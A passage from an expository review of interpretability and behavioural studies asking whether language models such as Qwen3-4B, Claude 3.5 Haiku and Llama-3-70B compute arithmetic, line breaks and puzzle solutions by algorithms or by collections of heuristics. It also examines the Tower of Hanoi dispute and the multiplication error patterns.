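The causal evidence is weaker. Wen and colleagues shifted last-layer activations from their average when the model correctly answers 4 towards their average when it correctly answers 5, and the answer changed accordingly. Smaller shifts were enough when the model had already made an off-by-one error. But shifting activations in this direction would probably raise the score of 5 even if the direction had nothing to do with carrying. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't located a circuit for the whole computation.

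If this account is right, Qwen3-4B doesn't use the schoolbook method, with its exact carries. Its procedure also differs from that of the small networks, since estimating Φ requires information about magnitude and modular addition doesn't. Researchers at Anthropic have described a related combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Estimating and rounding is a compact, ordered procedure, and it would be an algorithm for the whole domain if the estimate were precise enough. With noise of 0.05, the model carries out the algorithm unreliably and makes mistakes in predictable places.

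### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Qwen3-4B seems to do something less systematic when it compares measurements. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The textbook procedure is to convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and units of size s₁ and s₂, the right answer depends on the sign of

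(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

Here the difference in numbers is about 1.96 and the difference in units is −2, which gives −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models were accurate when this total was far from zero and much less accurate close to it. That alone doesn't count against the textbook procedure, because a model that converted units with a little noise would make mistakes in the same region. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other, using simple regressions on different sets of cues. For Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, these explained the following shares of the variation:

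| Cues | All questions | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths converted to a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

On close comparisons, which number is larger and which unit is larger predict the model's preferences very well, while the exact quantities barely predict them. If the model converted the units and made random errors, these cues shouldn't help this much. The model appears to weigh "110 is more than 1.2" against "a metre is more than a centimetre" without adequately accounting for how much more. The researchers also intervened on the model's activations and could shift its answers more effectively along directions aligned with the differences in number and unit than along directions aligned with the alternatives.

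This is a bag of heuristics in the full sense, because neither cue gives the right answer across the whole domain, and neither does their crude combination. More precision alone would turn it into an algorithm, since the two exact differences always add up to the right answer. But Qwen3-4B hasn't learned to use them that precisely, even though the task is easier to state than adding three ten-digit numbers. So finding a compact procedure for one kind of arithmetic in a model is poor evidence that the same model has one for another kind.

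## What has been seen inside production models

Researchers could reverse-engineer addition in GPT-J, Llama and Qwen because those models' weights are public. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but since March 2025 its own interpretability researchers have published detailed accounts of what they found inside them. For the tasks they examined, nobody has to extrapolate from a small network.

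Their first subject was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and described as its lightweight production model.

### How an attribution graph is made

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of how neurons affect one another would be nearly unreadable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this in *Circuit Tracing* by training a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLP layers using more interpretable units called features. Ideally, each feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or text about Texas. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

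A feature in layer ℓ reads the residual stream xˡ and becomes active if its input passes a threshold. In symbols, the activities of that layer's features are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ),

where JumpReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, so the reconstruction of layer ℓ's output adds up contributions from all the features so far:

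ŷˡ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_dec^(m→ℓ) aᵐ

Training brings ŷˡ close to the real MLP output while keeping the number of active features small. To explain what Claude does on a particular prompt, the researchers then:

1. run Claude on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and what each MLP layer outputs;
2. run the replacement model with those attention patterns held fixed, adding error terms that make up any difference from the real outputs, so that the two models agree exactly on this prompt;
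3. compute how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t, which is A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}, the activity of s times the strength of its connection to t;
4. discard the minor features and connections, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained;
5. group features that play the same role, by hand, and label the groups.

The resulting attribution graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the replacement model could produce the same outputs as Claude through a different mechanism. To test it, the researchers suppress or inject a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

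### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to about a dozen kinds of behaviour. In the simplest case, Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a stored direct association between the two cities.

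In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it first identifies the state and then its capital. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but only when the researchers applied them more strongly.

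Claude has to store the individual facts, but chaining them is a procedure, and a model that can do it doesn't need a separate entry for every pair of a city and a capital. But the same graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the procedure and the shortcut operate side by side. The researchers found such parallel paths on almost every prompt.

### 36 + 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph divides into separate paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, which gives the approximate size of the answer. Another uses only the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

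A model that adds this way doesn't need a carry, because the approximate size determines the tens digit once the last digit is known. It does need an intermediate step between the inputs and the sum. A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. A feature that responded to every sum of 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, would also have to respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two problems use the same four digits and so give it the same total input. Neither of them equals 5. The features for specific pairs of digits, which the researchers call lookup-table features, provide the intermediate step.

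Suppressing the features for the 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. When they suppressed the feature for the pair 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over about five numbers, as expected if only the approximate size remained.

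Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". This may understate what the model does. An estimate that is off by less than five, together with the correct last digit, always determines the right sum, and the interventions show that Claude uses the two quantities separately. However, the method may not be compact. The estimate seems to come from many overlapping features for particular ranges of numbers, and nothing suggests that these features would work for longer numbers. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the researchers counted 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 problems. Some of these may be fragments of the waves found in GPT-J, but others, such as a feature for sums that begin with 95, don't fit a wave.

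The paths had the same structure in the 18-layer model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it was less clear. This directly supports the premise that mechanisms persist as models grow, but only for one task and two models, and Anthropic hasn't published the size of either.

The last-digit path also works outside bare sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical observations, a spreadsheet of costs, and citations of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume 36 appeared in 1995, and adding 36 to 1959 gives that year. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A table of memorised sums for arithmetic prompts wouldn't explain this. It is still unknown how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

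Model size affected how general the features were. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much of the computation used features common to all three languages. The researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in each language, although they had to set the new features to about four times their normal strength. Paragraphs and their translations shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different scripts. Someone who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much the larger one reuses its mechanisms.

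### Choosing the rhyme first

Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme when it reached the last word.

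The researchers tested whether these features affected what the model wrote. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit". The features also affected earlier words in the line, including the "like" that comes before "rabbit". Interventions on the planned word worked only at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

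*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. The replacement model used to study Claude may lack features for some words, or Claude may not always plan. Rhyming also doesn't have one right answer for each input, as addition does, so this finding can't show that Claude implements an algorithm in that sense. It does show that the model computes an intermediate quantity early and uses it several words later.

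### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in these cases their descriptions cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement model is also a rough copy. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. When tested on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but without high confidence, the replacement model on its own predicted the same token 50% of the time. The graphs fill this gap with error terms, which nobody can interpret.

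Two models can agree on a prompt but use different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the two models respond to small changes. One layer after a change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The case studies were an easier test, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the most effect.

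Attribution graphs also don't show why a head attends where it does, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the head attended there because "Aunt" preceded it. That missing step is the main part of induction, the best-documented mechanism in small transformers. Failing to find an algorithm with these graphs is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

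### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most complete account of a procedure in a production model concerns line breaks. Much of the text language models learn from has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict when the next word won't fit. Its input tokens don't show how many characters they contain. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

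In their main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model proceeds roughly as follows:

1. **Count the characters so far.** Attention heads in the first two layers look back towards the last line break. Each makes a crude estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for unusually long or short ones. The sum of their outputs is much more accurate than any one of them.
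2. **Work out the width.** A similar process counts the characters between earlier line breaks and stores the result at the line-break tokens.
3. **Compare the two.** Other attention heads, called boundary heads, detect how close the current count is to the width, which gives the number of characters remaining, in this case 8.
4. **Compare the remaining space with the next word.** The model has already begun to predict "aluminum". Since ten characters don't fit into eight, it predicts a line break instead.

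Claude stores the count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions of the residual stream. A straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each of 150 counts would take up too much space.

A curve also makes the comparison in step 3 easy. In a simplified version with a single circle, the count i has the coordinates (cos wi, sin wi) and the width k has the coordinates (cos wk, sin wk). If a boundary head rotates the count forward by ε characters and takes the dot product with the width, the result is

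cos(w(i + ε − k)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. Multiplying two positions on a straight line would give no such peak. Claude uses several boundary heads with different values of ε, because a single head responds similarly to, for example, 5 and 17 remaining characters.

The Clock algorithm scores its candidate answers with the same formula, cos(w(a + b − c)). Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a few waves describe it almost as well as any description with the same number of dimensions could. A production model therefore uses an operation known from tiny networks for a different task. This supports the idea that models of different sizes use similar operations, but it doesn't show that they share any whole algorithm.

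The causal evidence is strong. Deleting the six dimensions that hold the count greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the representation of a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prose drew those heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

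This result fits the causal claim about algorithms better than the addition result does, because it involves few quantities, its steps have an order, and the same procedure covers every width tested. It is still approximate. A probe that reads the count early in the model is typically off by about five characters. The team also doesn't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles uncertainty about the next word.

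Described as features, the count consists of ten overlapping units that each respond to a range of positions, which looks like a collection of rules. The researchers saw the simple comparison only when they treated the units as points on one curve. A similar change of description could reveal a simple procedure behind the many features for addition.

Line breaking was a favourable task to study. Gurnee and colleagues recommend tasks that are common in training and that the model does consistently well, because these probably have cleaner mechanisms. Results from open models suggest some caution about generalising. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They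 found the curves when a quantity could be read off individual tokens, but not when the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning.

### "Next-token predictor"

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander used the line-break study against people who call language models mere next-token predictors. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he argues that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproducing. Human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input, according to the theory of predictive coding. Training on next-token prediction likewise shaped Claude, but it doesn't tell us what kind of computation happens inside.

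Line breaks are a useful example because a line break is itself a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. To do it, Claude estimates two lengths, compares them, and checks the result against a third, rather than merely looking up how often a line break follows the previous word. This one case refutes the claim that a system trained to predict tokens can contain only statistics about which tokens follow which.

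Alexander goes further, claiming that the structures prediction creates in humans and AIs "look like good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 includes carrying the one, but the attribution graph shows no such step. Alexander would probably place the graph at a lower level of description, along with the line-break study's curves, which he compares to structures in the human brain. If so, the line-break study is evidence only about that lower level, and his claim about normal thinking needs separate support.

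Alexander also contrasts the curves only with a crude table of token frequencies, and leaves out the bag of heuristics. He calls his explanation of the geometry "extremely half-hearted", though he is about right on why the model needs more than one dimension and fewer than a hundred. His argument doesn't depend on these details. It rebuts a bad reason for thinking that language models lack algorithms, but doesn't establish how many they have.

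### Newer Claude models

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They didn't build attribution graphs. They used a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the residual stream for each word in the model's vocabulary. The lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

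J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

the average effect of a small change in that layer on the final layer, at the same position or later ones, over a thousand texts. Applying J_ℓ to an activation and reading off the highest-scoring words gives a list of things that the activation inclines the model to say, now or later.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer implied by the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

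In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. As a complementary test, researchers deleted the most active lens directions. In its heaviest form, the deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. So researchers can change the model's answers through these directions, and the model also needs them for this kind of reasoning.

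The arithmetic example bears most directly on algorithms. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 without writing any steps. Across the model's layers, the lens's top-ranked value was first 21, then 42, and finally 49. Activation patching confirmed that these values matter at the depths where they appear. A bag of heuristics that contributed directly to the final answer would not need to produce the two intermediate results in order. The experiment doesn't show how the model carries out each addition or multiplication.

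In other experiments, the results depended on the task. The researchers swapped one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital, language or continent. Of 192 swaps, 76 produced the implied answer, and 101 did when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worst. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, exchanging the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same exchange had no effect on where it broke its lines. The model apparently uses one representation of the count to wrap text and another to answer questions about it, so an algorithm found in one task may not be the one the model uses in another, even when both need the same number.

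### Open models with 70 and 405 billion parameters

Outside the companies, the largest causal studies use Meta's Llama 3 models. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories and asked it what a character believes a container holds. In one example, one character fills a bottle with beer and another fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does.

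They found that the model labels characters, objects and contents by the order in which they appear. To answer a question, it uses the labels of the character and the object to find the label of the matching contents, then uses that label to retrieve the word. The researchers separated these last two steps by patching. When they copied the contents label from a second story into the first, the model answered with the word that had that label in the first story, not the word from the second. They report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B. The mechanism works by reference, like a computer program that stores the address of a value, and doesn't depend on which names or drinks the story mentions.

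Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama-3-70B continues patterns such as ABA when the items are arbitrary tokens. They identified three groups of attention heads. Early heads convert tokens into abstract roles, such as "the first item". Middle heads work like induction heads but continue the sequence of roles instead of tokens. Later heads retrieve the token that fills the predicted role. The induction mechanism found in two-layer networks seems to be one part of this longer procedure, which could not have been discovered by studying two-layer networks alone.

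Both studies used short, artificial prompts with a clear rule. They show that models of this size can refer to things by role or position, but they don't show how often the models do so in ordinary text.

### The age, size and availability of these models

| Models | Released | Parameters | Weights | Tasks studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | public | beliefs, abstract patterns |
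| Llama-3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | public | beliefs |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | unpublished | private | addition, two-step recall, rhymes, line breaks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | September to November 2025 | unpublished | private | two-step questions, arithmetic, counting |

Anthropic's researchers call Claude 3.5 Haiku a frontier model, although it was the company's lightweight model at the time and was more than two years old by December 2026. Opus 4.5 was among the most capable models when it came out in late 2025, so the results on it are evidence about a frontier model of that time. The strongest models of December 2026 are considerably more capable. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-405B, although it uses only some of them for each token.

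Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments without Anthropic's help, but they can try the same methods on open models. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, offers tools for circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens, and Gurnee's team has shared attribution graphs of line breaking in two open models, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. To apply attribution graphs to a model like Kimi K3, researchers would first have to train a replacement model for it. Ameisen and colleagues describe this training as a significant expense even for the models they studied.

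The choice of tasks limits these results more than the age of the models does. Lindsey's team published cases where their method worked, Gurnee's team chose a task because the model does it well, and the two-step questions have intermediate answers that the researchers knew in advance. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether large models contain algorithms at all. But nobody drew the tasks at random from what people ask these models to do, so the results can't be used to estimate how much of a model's work depends on algorithms.

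## What performance and errors reveal about mechanism

Where nobody has looked inside a model, researchers have to infer its mechanism from what it gets right and wrong.

The following predictions about performance and errors are reasonable, but each can mislead. A model that runs an algorithm should stay accurate as inputs get longer or rarer, because the same steps apply to all of them. Its mistakes should be failures of particular steps, such as a missed carry. A model that relies on heuristics should do worst on problems that were rare in its training data.

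A model that follows a correct procedure still has more chances to make a mistake on longer problems. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. A model may therefore be using an algorithm even if its accuracy falls as problems get longer. A large enough set of heuristics could also keep accuracy stable across the range that the test samples.

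Failures on rare inputs also don't show whether a model runs an algorithm. The modular addition transformer runs one, but it would still fail on a number missing from its training data.

The type of mistake does not always show which step went wrong, either. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply, and its remaining errors were almost always digits that were off by one. Either a carry that is one too high or a small error in the angle that represents the digit would cause this.

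### Forward passes, written steps and tools

A model can multiply 4,736 by 9,184 inside its forward passes, in a chain of thought, or with an external tool. A forward pass is one run through the layers that produces one token. If the model has to answer immediately, it must keep all the intermediate quantities in its activations. In a chain of thought, it can write down the partial products and carries and read them back. With a tool, it writes a line of code that does the multiplication.

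These methods place very different demands on the weights. To write out the schoolbook method, a model must produce single-digit sums and products, which it can memorise, and choose the next line. The model and the text it writes together implement an algorithm, which the model may have learned from textbooks. To use a calculator, the model only has to recognise the problem and copy the numbers correctly.

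The findings in small networks mainly concern forward passes. Frontier models now solve many hard problems by writing out steps and using tools, so they could do long arithmetic by algorithm without containing anything like the Clock.

Satariyan and her co-authors' network shows how much performance depends on the method. It has 4.8 million parameters, and they trained it on a million products of two four-digit numbers. When it had to answer directly, with spaces between the digits, the best of three runs got 89% of products exactly right, and activation patching indicated that it used an internal carry. Without spaces, a single run reached only 1%. When the network could write out its intermediate work, it reached 100% after 13,000 training steps, compared with 100,000 for the direct version. Someone who saw only the 1% score might have concluded that a network of this size can't learn multiplication.

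### Written addition after post-training

If a model's written steps are part of its algorithm, hiding a written carry should make the answer wrong. Dalton (2026) tested this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using sums of two numbers with two, four or six digits. The model was Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, which follows general training on text. These stages are fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify.

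Dalton first looked for carries inside the model. Linear probes decoded them about equally well in the fine-tuned and final checkpoints, but interventions mostly failed. On 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the fine-tuned checkpoint and 12.5% of the time in the final one. Activation patching never produced it. These failures resemble the unsuccessful search for a carry in Llama 3.1. The model may still use a carry in some form or place Dalton didn't try.

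The written steps changed more during post-training. The final checkpoint was 6.2 percentage points more accurate with a chain of thought than without one, while the earlier checkpoints showed no significant gain. However, the final checkpoint's gain did not differ significantly from the fine-tuned checkpoint's. Dalton also gave each checkpoint the steps the others had written. All three did best with steps from the final checkpoint, so reinforcement learning seems to have improved how the model writes steps more than how it uses them. But a checkpoint that receives good steps might just copy the answer from them.

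Dalton tested which lines matter by stopping the model from attending to some of them as it continued. Hiding a line that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", did about as much harm as hiding a random line. The line before it had usually already stated the carry, so the model could recover it from there. Hiding both lines made the final checkpoint change the digit in that column more often than hiding a random pair did.

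This is moderate evidence that the written carry takes part in the computation. Hiding the two lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect. A model can also rely on written steps without using them well. The preference-trained checkpoint was about as sensitive to lines about carries as the final one, but its accuracy didn't improve to match. On subtraction, the checkpoints differed less in how much they depended on lines about borrowing.

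### Multiplication errors

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, studied mistakes models make when they have no room to write out their steps. They gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five open models, none much larger than 3 billion parameters, and limited each answer to ten tokens.

They expected errors to cluster where the estimated carry is close to a whole number, as Wen and colleagues had found in addition. But that account fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers worse than a flat line did. Accuracy still generally fell as problems involved more carrying.

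Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. For 47 × 36 = 1,692, the model would be much more likely to write 1,672 than 1,682. In the two highest columns, however, most errors were off by one. Wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average.

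The errors therefore suggest that the model tracks a product's rough size and the parity of its tens digit more reliably than its exact digits. Whether the tens digit is odd depends only on the product's remainder after division by 20, so a Fourier feature with period 20 would be enough to get the parity right, but so would a rule of thumb such as "the tens digit of this product is odd." The error pattern is evidence of a quantity that the model probably represents, but it doesn't show how the model computes that quantity.

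The pattern also varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B showed no parity effect, possibly because they were too inaccurate. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate overall than Qwen3.5-2B but preserved parity only 69.5% of the time, so models with similar accuracy can evidently multiply in different ways, even within one family.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument from failure concerns puzzles with written solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

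Claude solved the puzzle almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which takes 255. Beyond some size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle. Near that point the models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities.

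The sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the right procedure with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 97% of the time with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in interpreting a similar result in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They report sharp drops in performance on nine puzzles for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that an algorithm should degrade gradually, so they take the sharp drops as a sign of heuristics. But they also estimate the chance of success over L moves as pᴸ, where p is the accuracy per move. On the Tower of Hanoi, this formula predicts a sharp drop whatever method the model uses.

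*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves in a puzzle's solution measures how much a model has to write, not how hard the problem is. It reports that several models, when asked for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the original paper's puzzles had no solution.

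In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest cases of River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people safely across a river, but replied that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also argued that running out of space can't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, since the first error with eight disks typically came around move 40. They said that programs that solve these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't test whether a model can carry out the steps.

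Much of this dispute is about where the algorithm runs. The models could write a correct program for a computer to run, but they couldn't reliably carry out the same procedure themselves in writing. Neither result shows what happens in a single forward pass.

One of Shojaee and colleagues' observations does suggest that training frequency affects performance. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and they suspect that examples of River Crossing with several pairs are rare on the web. But River Crossing also requires a search among possible moves, whereas a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, so the comparison can't show whether rarity or difficulty explains the gap.

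### Accumulated noise and hard steps

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a more detailed account of how accuracy could collapse without any change of method. They found that independent errors at each step don't fit the data well. They propose instead that small errors in attention build up over a long text until they push the model to a wrong token. For a task of length c, the predicted accuracy is

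a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version, r measures the noise and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r at 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Accuracy starts high and then falls quickly, even though the procedure is the same at every length.

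They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models an explicit rule for each move and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the decline. But a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many declines, and a version that assumed errors accumulate differently fitted comparably well. The result therefore shows only that noise could explain the collapse.

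The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, which varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When Raju and Netrapalli told the model exactly which steps to follow, the formula fitted again. They suspect that the model normally switches between methods depending on how long the numbers are, in which case it has no single algorithm for addition.

Noise doesn't explain every failure. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy and asked for each move in a separate prompt, so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect later ones. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step, which is low enough for majority voting to work well.

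In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces have to swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. At most steps o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors, but at a few steps they were wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with n = 16 but none with n = 15. If errors were equally likely at every step, the larger puzzle would be harder, because it takes 33 more moves.

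The hard steps also differed between models, so the difficulty of the puzzle positions alone doesn't explain them. This pattern looks more like a set of rules that misses some cases than a general procedure that fails at random. But when the models also had to predict several moves ahead, they did better on the hard steps, which suggests that they could often apply the strategy once they had more context.

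### Easy questions for current models

The newest models in these puzzle tests date from late 2025, and the most useful evidence on current models comes from much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same reasoning. Each model answered each question six times, without tools.

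The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each:

∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4),

where cⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six to question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One mistake in 24 answers cuts a family's score from 1 to 5/15, or a third. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

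About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a position. These errors provide little evidence about algorithms, because even a perfect counting procedure gives the wrong total if the model fails to detect a key hidden behind another key.

Questions about arithmetic, sorting and following symbolic rules are more relevant. The table gives the strict score on those questions at different levels of reasoning effort, with the average number of reasoning tokens each model used over the whole test.

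| Model | Lower effort | Reasoning tokens | Highest effort | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 14 | 98.3% | 204 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 29 | 97.5% | 6,616 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 787 | 97.5% | 9,852 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 125 | 83.3% | 2,951 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.2% | 0 | 69.6% | 3,473 |

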